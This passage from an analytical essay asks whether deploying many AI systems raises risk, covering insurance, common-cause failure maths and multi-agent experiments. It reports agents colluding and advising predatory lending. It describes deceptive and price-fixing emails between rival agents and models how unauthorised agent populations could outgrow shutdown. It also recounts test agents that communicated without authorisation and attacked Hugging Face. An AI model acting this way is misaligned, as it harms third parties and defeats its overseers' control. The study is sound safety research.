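In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, considers how such checks might work. Developers could train some AIs only to find and fix security holes. An AI with bad intentions might keep quiet about a hole to use it later, but one rewarded only for reporting holes would lose reward by keeping quiet, especially if several others were searching for the same ones. Other AIs could audit highly rated answers at random for evidence that they were misleading.

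Karnofsky sees two ways that using AIs to check one another could fail. The AIs might cooperate against people, or their arguments might become too difficult for people to judge. Later experiments have examined the first possibility. For the second, he compares the human referee to an eight-year-old listening to one adult accuse another of lying. Karnofsky does not offer checks and balances as a reason to do without regulators, and his examples depend on someone choosing the auditors and giving them different incentives from the systems they audit. Deploying many AIs does not by itself create this arrangement, but either a developer or an outside agency could set it up.

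### The danger of a central authority

People who see safety in having many AI systems often worry about what a central authority would do with its power. If one body decides which AIs may exist, its mistakes affect everyone. A government that controlled the few permitted systems could use them to watch its opponents, and there might be no independent system able to expose it.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect such an authority to keep growing. As training became cheaper, a government that wanted to keep powerful models from people who might misuse them would have to restrict the publication of model weights, then ordinary online access, and perhaps the movements of researchers. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis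 of online banking.

This objection is stronger against a world agency that halts AI development than against a national regulator that can block a few models and has to defend its decisions in court. Power could also become concentrated without a new institution. Three companies already supply the models behind most deployments, and voters cannot remove their managers.

Mutual checks also work only if defence can keep up with attack. If developers solved misalignment completely, every AI would do exactly what its owner wanted, but a hundred governments, companies and rich individuals might own very powerful ones. If whoever struck first could destroy the others' ability to respond, each owner would have a reason to strike before somebody else did. One owner is enough to start a conflict, so the risk would rise with the number of owners. Attackers seem to have a physical advantage, because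 blowing up a building is easier than making one that no explosion can damage.

One good answer is that if a first strike worked so reliably, the first owner of such an AI could use it to stop anyone else from building one, so there would never be a hundred owners. Another is that retaliation has deterred nuclear war for decades, though among only nine states, which usually know who has fired at them. An AI attack could be much harder to trace.

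The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders in cybersecurity can search their own systems for holes before attackers find them, and that tools that do this far faster than people have been freely available for years. They admit that defenders fared much worse on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defence looks harder in biology, because a new vaccine takes months while a software company can send out a fix within hours. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose controlling the materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA. More AI systems could therefore make software safer while making an engineered disease more likely.

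### Making developers pay

The third argument is that nobody needs to predict how AI will fail if the company responsible has to pay when it does. Courts already make companies pay in small cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund that the airline did not offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible under existing law and made it pay.

Courts can even demand more care than an industry normally takes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner lost cargo in a storm after failing to provide a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the owner negligent because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A court might likewise rule against an AI developer for omitting a cheap safety test, even if all its rivals omitted it too. This partly answers premise 2, that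 no developer's restraint binds the others, because one company's good practice can help show what was reasonable for the rest.

With insurance, companies would pay regular premiums instead of occasional court judgments. An insurer that covers an AI agent has to pay if the agent does damage, so it has reason to test the agent, charge careless companies more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout and colleagues think insurers can also move faster than legislators, who tend to regulate a new technology too early or too late. They expect billions of dollars of cover to be available by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

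The insurance market is far from that. In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that did not mention AI or charge for covering it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, and policies written specifically for AI usually limit coverage to tens of millions of dollars.

### Accumulation risk

Insurers keep their limits low mainly because of *accumulation risk*, the danger that one event will hit many of their customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies run the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a defect in that model. The insurer pays nothing in most years, but about once a century it owes $1 billion. Its average loss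 is still $10 million a year, but an insurer that collected only that much in premiums would go bankrupt.

A shared model is only one way for this to happen. Trout and colleagues also list:

- a failure at one of the three cloud companies that supply about 60% of the computing that agents rely on;
- a bug in a popular application, like the flaw researchers found that could leak customer data from any agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce;
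- malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another;
- a court ruling that suddenly makes many customers liable for the same thing.

Most companies that build applications reduce the danger by keeping a second developer's model in reserve, and frequent updates reduce it further by removing old flaws before they can cause years of claims. But an insurer cannot check these precautions unless it knows which models its customers use, and most insurers do not ask.

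Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could probably cope with a disaster costing the low tens of billions of dollars. Insurers might withdraw after a larger one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies, and airlines and builders whose contracts required cover had to stop work until the government stepped in. An AI disaster could have the same effect on every business that uses agents, including those whose agents had done nothing wrong.

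### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power had this problem in the 1950s, when American electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance and insurers would not cover the worst accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers provided $60 million of cover for each large reactor and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability at $560 million. A government study from the same year put the property damage from the worst accident at $7 billion, more than twelve times the cap.

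From 1975 Congress gradually replaced the government's share with an industry pool. If an accident at one plant costs more than its private insurance covers, the operators of all the other large reactors have to contribute, at well over $100 million per reactor. Trout and colleagues would like to adapt this structure for AI:

| Losses | Who pays for a nuclear accident | Possible counterpart for AI |
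|---|---|---|
| The first $500 million or so | Private insurers | Private insurers, once they can measure the risk |
| The next $13 billion or so | All reactor operators together | A mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers |
| Anything more | The government | The government, in return for security and transparency requirements |

The government's promise in the last row specifies no amount. The Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary. No accident has yet called on that promise or the industry pool. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the private cover.

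A pool gives each member a reason to watch the others. This could help with AI, where developers have been reluctant to criticise one another's safety. But a pool needs enough members, and the nuclear pool draws on more than 90 reactors. If the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index split a $13 billion bill equally, each would owe about $1.4 billion, which the largest could easily afford. If a disaster cost $100 billion, each would owe about $11 billion, and the smaller ones would go bankrupt.

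### A loss larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and each year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. A safety measure that removed the risk for $300 million a year would be worth the cost to society, but the developer would save money by refusing it. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. A liability cap makes it worse by reducing how much the company can lose. Kierans and colleagues note that Price-Anderson's cap limits what victims can claim without limiting the damage.

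Japan did not cap liability, and the outcome was similar. Its law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company responsible for all the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident, but required only 120 billion yen of cover for the plant. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, roughly three times the company's stock market value before the accident. The government advanced the money and took control of the company. The company had not built a high enough sea wall, even though its liability was unlimited.

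Gabriel Weil, a law professor who contributed to Trout and colleagues' study, proposes that courts award punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and does $5 million of damage, and a court finds that the same mistake had one chance in 10,000 of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, which the court could add to the award. The developer could afford it and would have good reason to prevent another escape. But the US Supreme Court is generally suspicious of punitive awards ten or more times the actual damage, and this one would be twenty times. The court would also have to estimate the chance of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates have no sound basis because there are no comparable past events to count, so anyone who accepted their argument would find it hard to rely on Weil's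 proposal.

Liability and insurance can therefore do much to address failures that a company could survive, including most harms a dot might cause its owner. They are weakest against the disasters that supporters of a licensing agency fear most, such as human extinction, after which no one could be held liable.

### What counts as a new institution

Courts, insurers and the sector regulators that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are all external institutions. This fourth group therefore mostly accepts that an outside body must check developers. Part of its dispute with the other three groups is over whether that body has to be new and whether it should deal only with AI.

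Even the insurance approach would probably need some new government involvement. A developer that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to buy full cover, so the law would have to require it. Governments have required insurance before without licensing each business. Early in the twentieth century, American states made employers insure against injuries to their workers, and Trout and colleagues report that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 as machines and safety practices improved. But insurers have also sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits, which is one reason Trout and colleagues want disclosure to be compulsory.

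Price-Anderson is poor evidence that insurance can replace a licensing agency, because the two work together. American law requires a reactor to be insured as a condition of its licence, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down an operator that lets its insurance lapse. A similar insurance scheme for AI could work without licensing, but some office would still have to decide which developers needed insurance and how much, and stop those that had none.

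## How the number of systems enters the risk, in theory

An office that decided how much insurance each AI developer needed would have to know how fast the risk grows with the number of systems in use, and so would a licensing agency. Premise 1 is only that the risk rises. Doubling the number of systems could double the risk or barely change it, depending mostly on how often systems fail for the same reason and on what they can do together but not alone.

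### When systems fail separately

Let p be the chance that one system causes a serious failure in a given year, and let N be the number of systems. Each system has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year safely. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all of them get through is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in 1,000, 100 systems have about a 10% chance of producing at least one failure in a year. With 1,000 systems the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 a failure is practically certain. A group of 1,000 systems averages one failure a year, but the chance of at least one is below 100% because some years have several failures and others have none.

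Even when p is tiny, the total risk can be significant if N is large. If the 50 million agents on Microsoft's register each had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in a year, and they failed independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5% a year. The unit of time also matters, because an agent that runs for ten minutes has far less opportunity to do harm than one that runs all year. Nuclear engineers account for this by counting accidents per reactor-year.

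### When one defect affects every copy

Dots that run on GPT-6 Astra share its defects, so they do not fail independently. Engineers describe this dependence with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment.

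Call this share b. Each system's failure probability p then has two parts, bp from the common cause and (1 − b)p from causes of its own. A year passes without any failure only if the common cause does not occur and no system fails by itself, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − bp)(1 − (1 − b)p)ᴺ

With 1,000 systems, p at one in 1,000 and b at 0.9, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10%, compared with 63% for independent systems. The average number of failures is still about one a year. The common cause has a 0.09% chance of occurring each year and makes all 1,000 systems fail when it does, which averages 0.9 failures a year, and separate causes add 0.1. Most years have no failures, but roughly once in 1,100 years all the systems fail together.

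Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to a million would leave the probability of that shared failure at 0.09%, but if it happened, a million copies would fail instead of 1,000.

### One failure or many

AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI risk, describes two routes to catastrophe. One organisation might deploy a highly capable misaligned system, and that might be enough. Or many businesses, though still a small share of all businesses, might each deploy a less capable one. Shared weights reduce the risk on the first route and increase it on the second. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in a year for 1,000 systems with p at one in 1,000, depending on how many have to fail:

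| Failures needed | Independent systems | Systems with b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | Effectively zero | 0.09% |

If a single failure is enough to cause the harm, independent systems are much more dangerous than systems that tend to fail together. If it takes six failures at once, the systems that fail together are more dangerous. A shop's fraud checks can deal with one unapproved refund request, but a few million on the same morning could overwhelm the shops and their banks. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on works best against failures that arrive one at a time.

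Using several models instead of one makes mass failures more likely but smaller. If the 1,000 systems run on ten unrelated models, with 100 copies of each, the chance of a mass failure in a year rises from 0.09% to 0.9%, but each failure affects 100 systems instead of 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that licensing would leave too few models is therefore strong if the danger is many systems failing together, but weak if a single bad model could cause a catastrophe, since every extra model could be the bad one.

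### Different developers, similar mistakes

Ten models are equivalent to ten independent ones only if they fail for different reasons. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies, contradicts or has no bearing on another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. Each model was wrong roughly a third of the time. All nine were wrong on the same 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

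The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent models. For n models with an average correlation of r, it is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind would never raise that figure above 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6. Some questions are hard for every model, but differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved.

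*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) converts Kohli's result to a beta factor of about 0.46. Industrial standards set an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for safety electronics with deliberately different designs. At American nuclear plants, about 1% of motor-driven pumps' failures to start affect both pumps in a pair, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Models from competing companies seem to share a far larger proportion of their failures than duplicate pumps do.

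Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that their figure is only indicative. It is at the upper end of what Kohli's data allow, and judging sentences differs from auditing an agent. For an auditor from the same model family as the system it audits, they assume 0.9 and have not measured it.

Even a rough estimate of the beta factor helps in judging whether AI systems could keep one another in check. Suppose each of several models misses 10% of the faults it examines. If their misses were independent, two models would both miss only 1% of faults. With a beta factor of 0.46, every model would miss the same 4.6%, no matter how many models checked.

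Using models from different developers reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study that used 21 AI judges to check labels on shopping products, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that separately developed models may come to process information in similar ways.

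The overlap may also be growing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to trade a share in 64 situations. After they set aside each model's sensible response to a wrong price, more capable pairs also behaved more alike, while having the same developer made no significant difference. Averaging over an unlimited number of such models would have removed only about half of the variation in a single model's behaviour. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

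Correlation does no harm when what the models share is correct. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the stock's true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. But when every AI trader read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times their level with random traders alone.

Knight and Leveson found something similar in human programmers decades ago, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recount. People independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment that also found many shared failures, this time among 48 programs that AI agents wrote using 23 models.

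### Safety methods with the same weak points

These errors all concern sentences, products, prices and code. No comparable measurement exists for misalignment, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) analyzes whether the methods developers use to prevent it would fail together. The paper compares seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail.

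If ten layers of protection each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the layers add no protection. Even weak dependence greatly increases the risk. With a beta factor of 0.1, meaning that 10% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables every layer, the chance that all ten fail is about 1%, a hundred million times higher than for independent layers.

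Three of the seven methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. A second version uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a strong model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai conclude that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

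- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Other methods would fill some of these gaps. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai think the two methods together would cover all but the last item on the list, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

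Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgment. It also counts conditions without estimating how likely each one is. Two methods that share five weaknesses could still be a strong combination if all five were improbable. But if Dung and Mai are broadly right, different companies share some causes of failure, because they train their models in much the same way. A regulator that made every developer use the same approved safety method could unintentionally make failures at different companies more likely to coincide.

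### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers, not copies of a model, decide whether to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that adding decision-makers can raise the risk even if all of them are careful and motivated only by the common good. They called this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose releasing a model would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates the net benefit with some error and releases the model if the estimate is positive. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each developer has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the release worthwhile. Using 0.16 as p in the first formula, the chance that at least one developer releases the model would be about 50% with four developers,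 79% with the nine in the Future of Life Institute's index, and 87% with the twelve that have published safety frameworks.

Only the highest estimate counts here, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, even though their average tends to be quite accurate. People who win auctions often overpay for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other settlers could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it harmless for it to happen.

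The calculation assumes that developers act on their first impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that a rational developer would notice that its choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their restraint is evidence against going ahead. The post considers 15 parties whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. If each acts on its own impression, a harmful release is 99% likely. If each reasons as the post recommends, the likelihood is about 43% by the post's formulas. A majority vote would cut it to about 2%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss similar reasoning but doubt that people can usually manage it.

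The example also assumes that developers err independently. If they all rely on the same tests and those tests miss a danger, a tenth developer adds little to the risk, but a vote among the ten also gives little protection.

The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to decide collectively but a weaker reason to create an outside institution. In 1974 American biologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar the following February. Where agreement fails, Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to laws and other existing institutions. But when each country sets its own laws, the most permissive one can decide for everyone, which supports the case for an international agency. The curse also works in reverse. If a release needed approval from nine separate regulators, the most pessimistic would decide,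 and useful models would stay off the market too often.

### When agents work together

A group of agents may also be able to do things that no member could do alone. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use a model from ecology to ask whether misaligned agents running without permission could form a self-sustaining population. In 1932, two ecologists found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species, cooperation matters so much that a population dies out below a certain size, called the *critical population size*, and grows above it.

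In each period, a population of N agents loses a fraction m of its members, for example because people shut them down. It also tries to add members, and the attempt succeeds with probability s. A success adds k new members for each existing one. The expected change over the period is:

N × (k × s − m)

The population grows if s is greater than m ÷ k, which is losses divided by gains. If the agents work separately, s depends only on how capable each one is. Doubling N then doubles both gains and losses, so a population of ten agents grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate as one of ten thousand, and there is no critical size.

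Cooperation changes this because s now rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through many branching possibilities, in which a larger group can explore more branches and share what it finds. Under their assumptions, every doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by the same percentage:

s(N) = 1 − (1 − s₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−g)

Here s₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and g measures how much cooperation helps. The critical size is the N at which s(N) equals m ÷ k:

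critical size = N₀ × ((1 − s₀) ÷ (1 − m ÷ k))^(1 ÷ g)

A test on a small group of agents can miss the risk from a larger one. Suppose a developer tests 16 agents together and they succeed 10% of the time. The population loses 10% of its members each period and would grow by 50% after a success, so it needs a 20% success rate to break even. Sixteen agents would therefore shrink by about 5% a period. But if g is 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%, and the critical size is 463. A group of 500 would then grow, even with no individual agent more capable than before.

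The critical size is very sensitive to g. It would be about 86 if g were twice as large and about 13,400 if g were half as large. Defenders also have considerable influence, since shutting down 12.5% of the agents in each period instead of 10% would raise the critical size from 463 to about 2,900.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- the mix of agents stays the same as the group grows;
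- the computers and other resources they need do not run short;
- a large group is no easier to detect than a small one, agent for agent;
- useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents, so they do not get in one another's way.

The third seems doubtful, since 10,000 unauthorised agents should attract more attention than ten. Crawley and Tanaka examine the last one themselves. If the useful work levels off in large groups, the critical size in one version of the example rises to about 550, and with a smaller g there is no critical size. If large groups become so congested that they achieve less, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

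Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They want developers to gradually enlarge groups in controlled conditions, measure how success changes, and repeat the exercise for each new model. Developers could do this voluntarily. But under Crawley and Tanaka's model, licensing has a weakness, because an agency that approved an agent after testing 16 copies would have learned little about how 10,000 would behave.

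### Which number matters, and how to measure it

The number of running copies gives premise 1 little support when the danger is a defect in the weights. When a failure depends on circumstances, such as a strange instruction or a misleading website that only one agent encounters, more copies mean more failures, although most would be small. The number of developers supports the premise better, because each developer makes its own decisions about release, but only if their judgments differ. The number of agents able to cooperate could matter most, but only if there is a threshold they could reach.

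Estimating b requires recording how many instances failed in each incident, which models they ran on and why they failed. American nuclear analysts can do this because Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures for the regulator. Even they are running short of data. Ma and colleagues count 164 such events from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020. There are many minor AI incidents to count, but using them to predict a catastrophe requires assuming that rare, serious failures have shared causes about as often as minor ones do.

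The useful test for developers would be to have several assess the same unreleased model without consulting one another, and measure how much their verdicts differ. For cooperating agents, it would be to measure success at many group sizes. Crawley and Tanaka found published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents, whereas OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

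Developers hold most of the records needed for these estimates. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reports, which would make some of these records available if each report included the model's name and the number of instances that failed.

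## What experiments and incidents show about many AI systems acting together

Researchers have begun to compare groups of AI agents with agents working alone. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into real companies' computers during tests, in one case as a group of hundreds. These experiments and incidents are early evidence on whether misalignment increases with the number of agents.

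### One agent against a team

The simplest experiment gives the same job to one agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, did this with 12 tasks. Ten were based on cases in which US regulators had punished a company, and in these the agents advised a business client whose most profitable option was harmful. In the other two, the agents wrote software, one program to recommend news articles from a set that included fake news and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

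One client was a bank that made most of its money from poor and minority borrowers who kept extending their loans. A single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to help target vulnerable people and proposed fairer loans. A team of agents running on the same model planned to look for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, and to keep records that would help the bank defend this to regulators. An AI judge gave the single agent 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value, and gave the team 2.5 and 5.5.

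On average, the Opus 4.1 teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this explains only part of the ethics gap. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap in the consultancy tasks fell from 2.9 to 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

Teams did worse partly because a manager had split up the work. An agent that was asked only for a financial projection had little reason to think about who might be harmed. When agents did object, the others didn't answer and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the request anyway. These teams had reviewers, but the reviewers did little, which is discouraging for anyone who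 hopes that AI systems will keep one another in check.

But the result depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and hospital tasks but stayed as large as before in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed little or no gap, in one case because single agents also scored badly. Training individual agents better can therefore make teams safer, but a developer would have to test the team to know whether it did.

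Shen and colleagues also varied the size of the teams. In the software tasks, single agents running on Opus 4.1 scored about 0.95 out of 1 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored between about 0.75 and 0.85. Most of the decline came with the move from one agent to a team, although Opus 4.5's scores kept falling as teams grew to eight. Among consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, size made little difference.

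### Rivals in a simulated market

Many deployed agents have different owners and no common manager. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents in this position in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation where agents run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and can email its rivals and see their prices. Its instructions are to make a profit, and they neither encourage nor forbid dishonesty.

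In 20 simulated runs with 13 models, typically with four agents at a time, agents sent one another 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues labelled 12.6% of these misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. False claims were the most common. In one price-fixing attempt, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to join it in charging $3 for water. Every run included misaligned emails, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one. An AI judge did most of the labelling, but a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records, and judges from two other model families produced similar results.

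More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send such emails, and circumstances mattered more. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, and 1.65 times as high when it was replying to a misaligned email. For an average email, being a reply to a misaligned one would raise the chance of misalignment from 12.6% to about 19%.

Bad behaviour that spread at this rate would soon die out. If each email gets one reply, 100 misaligned emails would lead to about seven extra misaligned replies, and those seven to less than one more. This assumes that the misaligned emails cause the extra misaligned replies, which the study cannot prove. It also assumes that each email has one reader, as in the simulation. A message that hundreds of agents could read might have much more influence.

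The groups were nearly all the same size, so the study cannot show whether adding competitors makes agents more dishonest. It also does not directly compare these agents with agents working alone, because a business without rivals cannot propose price-fixing to anyone.

### What changes in larger groups

Studying thousands of agents requires much simpler tasks. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses a naming game in which two randomly paired agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings, and nobody asks the group to agree.

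The study covered four models and 11 pairs of words. Running thousands of copies of a language model would have cost too much, so Flint and colleagues first measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of recent meetings. They then used these probabilities to simulate the agents, and checked that small simulated groups behaved like groups of actual language models.

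Groups often settled on a word that their members did not prefer individually. On its own, Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A developer that tested only groups of four would have wrongly predicted which word groups of six would favour.

Luck had a large effect in small groups, because the first few meetings could decide the outcome, but it averaged out in larger ones. Above a critical population size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The critical size was 2 members for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

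This is the best experimental evidence that group size matters in itself and that its effect is not proportional. The result is partly good for testers, because groups larger than the critical size should all behave in the same way, but nobody knows that size before measuring it. The critical size is also different from Crawley and Tanaka's threshold, above which a population of unauthorised agents would grow. Agreeing on a word does no harm, and Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that a group's preference differs from its members' preferences, which is much milder than an agent attacking a company.

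De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced words with opinions, such as support for renewable energy or fossil fuels. They asked one agent at a time for its opinion after telling it what all the others thought. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, with 50 agents in the main experiments, and found that one formula fitted nearly all of the results. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion is:

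½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. β measures how strongly agents conform, and h measures their own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2, the agents lean towards the first opinion, and 90% of the group currently holds the second, so m is −0.8. If the leaning h is 0.2, each agent chooses the first opinion only 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% who already hold it, so the group moves further towards the second opinion and stays there, against its members' own leaning. If h is 0.3, each agent chooses the first opinion 12% of the time, and the group gradually moves back towards it. In an evenly divided group, agents with these two values of h would seem fairly similar, choosing the first opinion 69% and 77% of the time.

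With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed a group to get stuck in this way, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds. On a question about gender, 35 of these agents shifted a group of 50 ordinary agents, and the group did not shift back after they left. On a question about energy, 225 of them had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of hostile agents could cause lasting shifts, but the 35 agents in the gender experiment made up more than 40% of the combined group.

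In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) gave groups a more realistic job. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, decided whether to dismiss security alerts or pass them to a human. Two alerts were almost identical, and an agent working alone was about equally likely to dismiss either, with a gap of 4 percentage points. When agents worked in a group without seeing one another's reasons, the gap was 28 points in the opposite direction.

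Magistrali and Shani then replaced some of the agents with adversaries that always voted to dismiss. Using only records of the group's behaviour before the attack, they predicted how often the honest agents would dismiss the alert:

| Adversaries among the 12 agents | Predicted dismissals | Measured dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The method also worked for groups of 24 and 48 agents. This suggests that records of normal operation could reveal how a group would respond to an attack, which is encouraging for oversight. After the adversaries left, the groups returned on average to roughly their earlier behaviour, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' groups did not on the gender question. The two findings are compatible because whether a group gets stuck depends on how strongly its members conform. But Magistrali and Shani told their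 agents to match one another, so their experiment cannot show how much agents would conform without that instruction.

The five studies differ a good deal in how much they reveal about numbers:

| Study | Group sizes | Does it test the effect of number? |
|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | 2 to more than 10,000, simulated | Yes, systematically |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 against teams of 2 to 16 | Yes, but only for small teams |
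| Magistrali and Shani | 1 against 12, with checks at 24 and 48 | Partly |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 50 in the main experiments | Mainly tests the group's starting opinions |
| Li and colleagues | Usually 4 | No |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. An agent passes an exercise by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The best outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to produce it.

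About 1,200 agents began to communicate without authorisation. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they took control of servers and obtained some private data.

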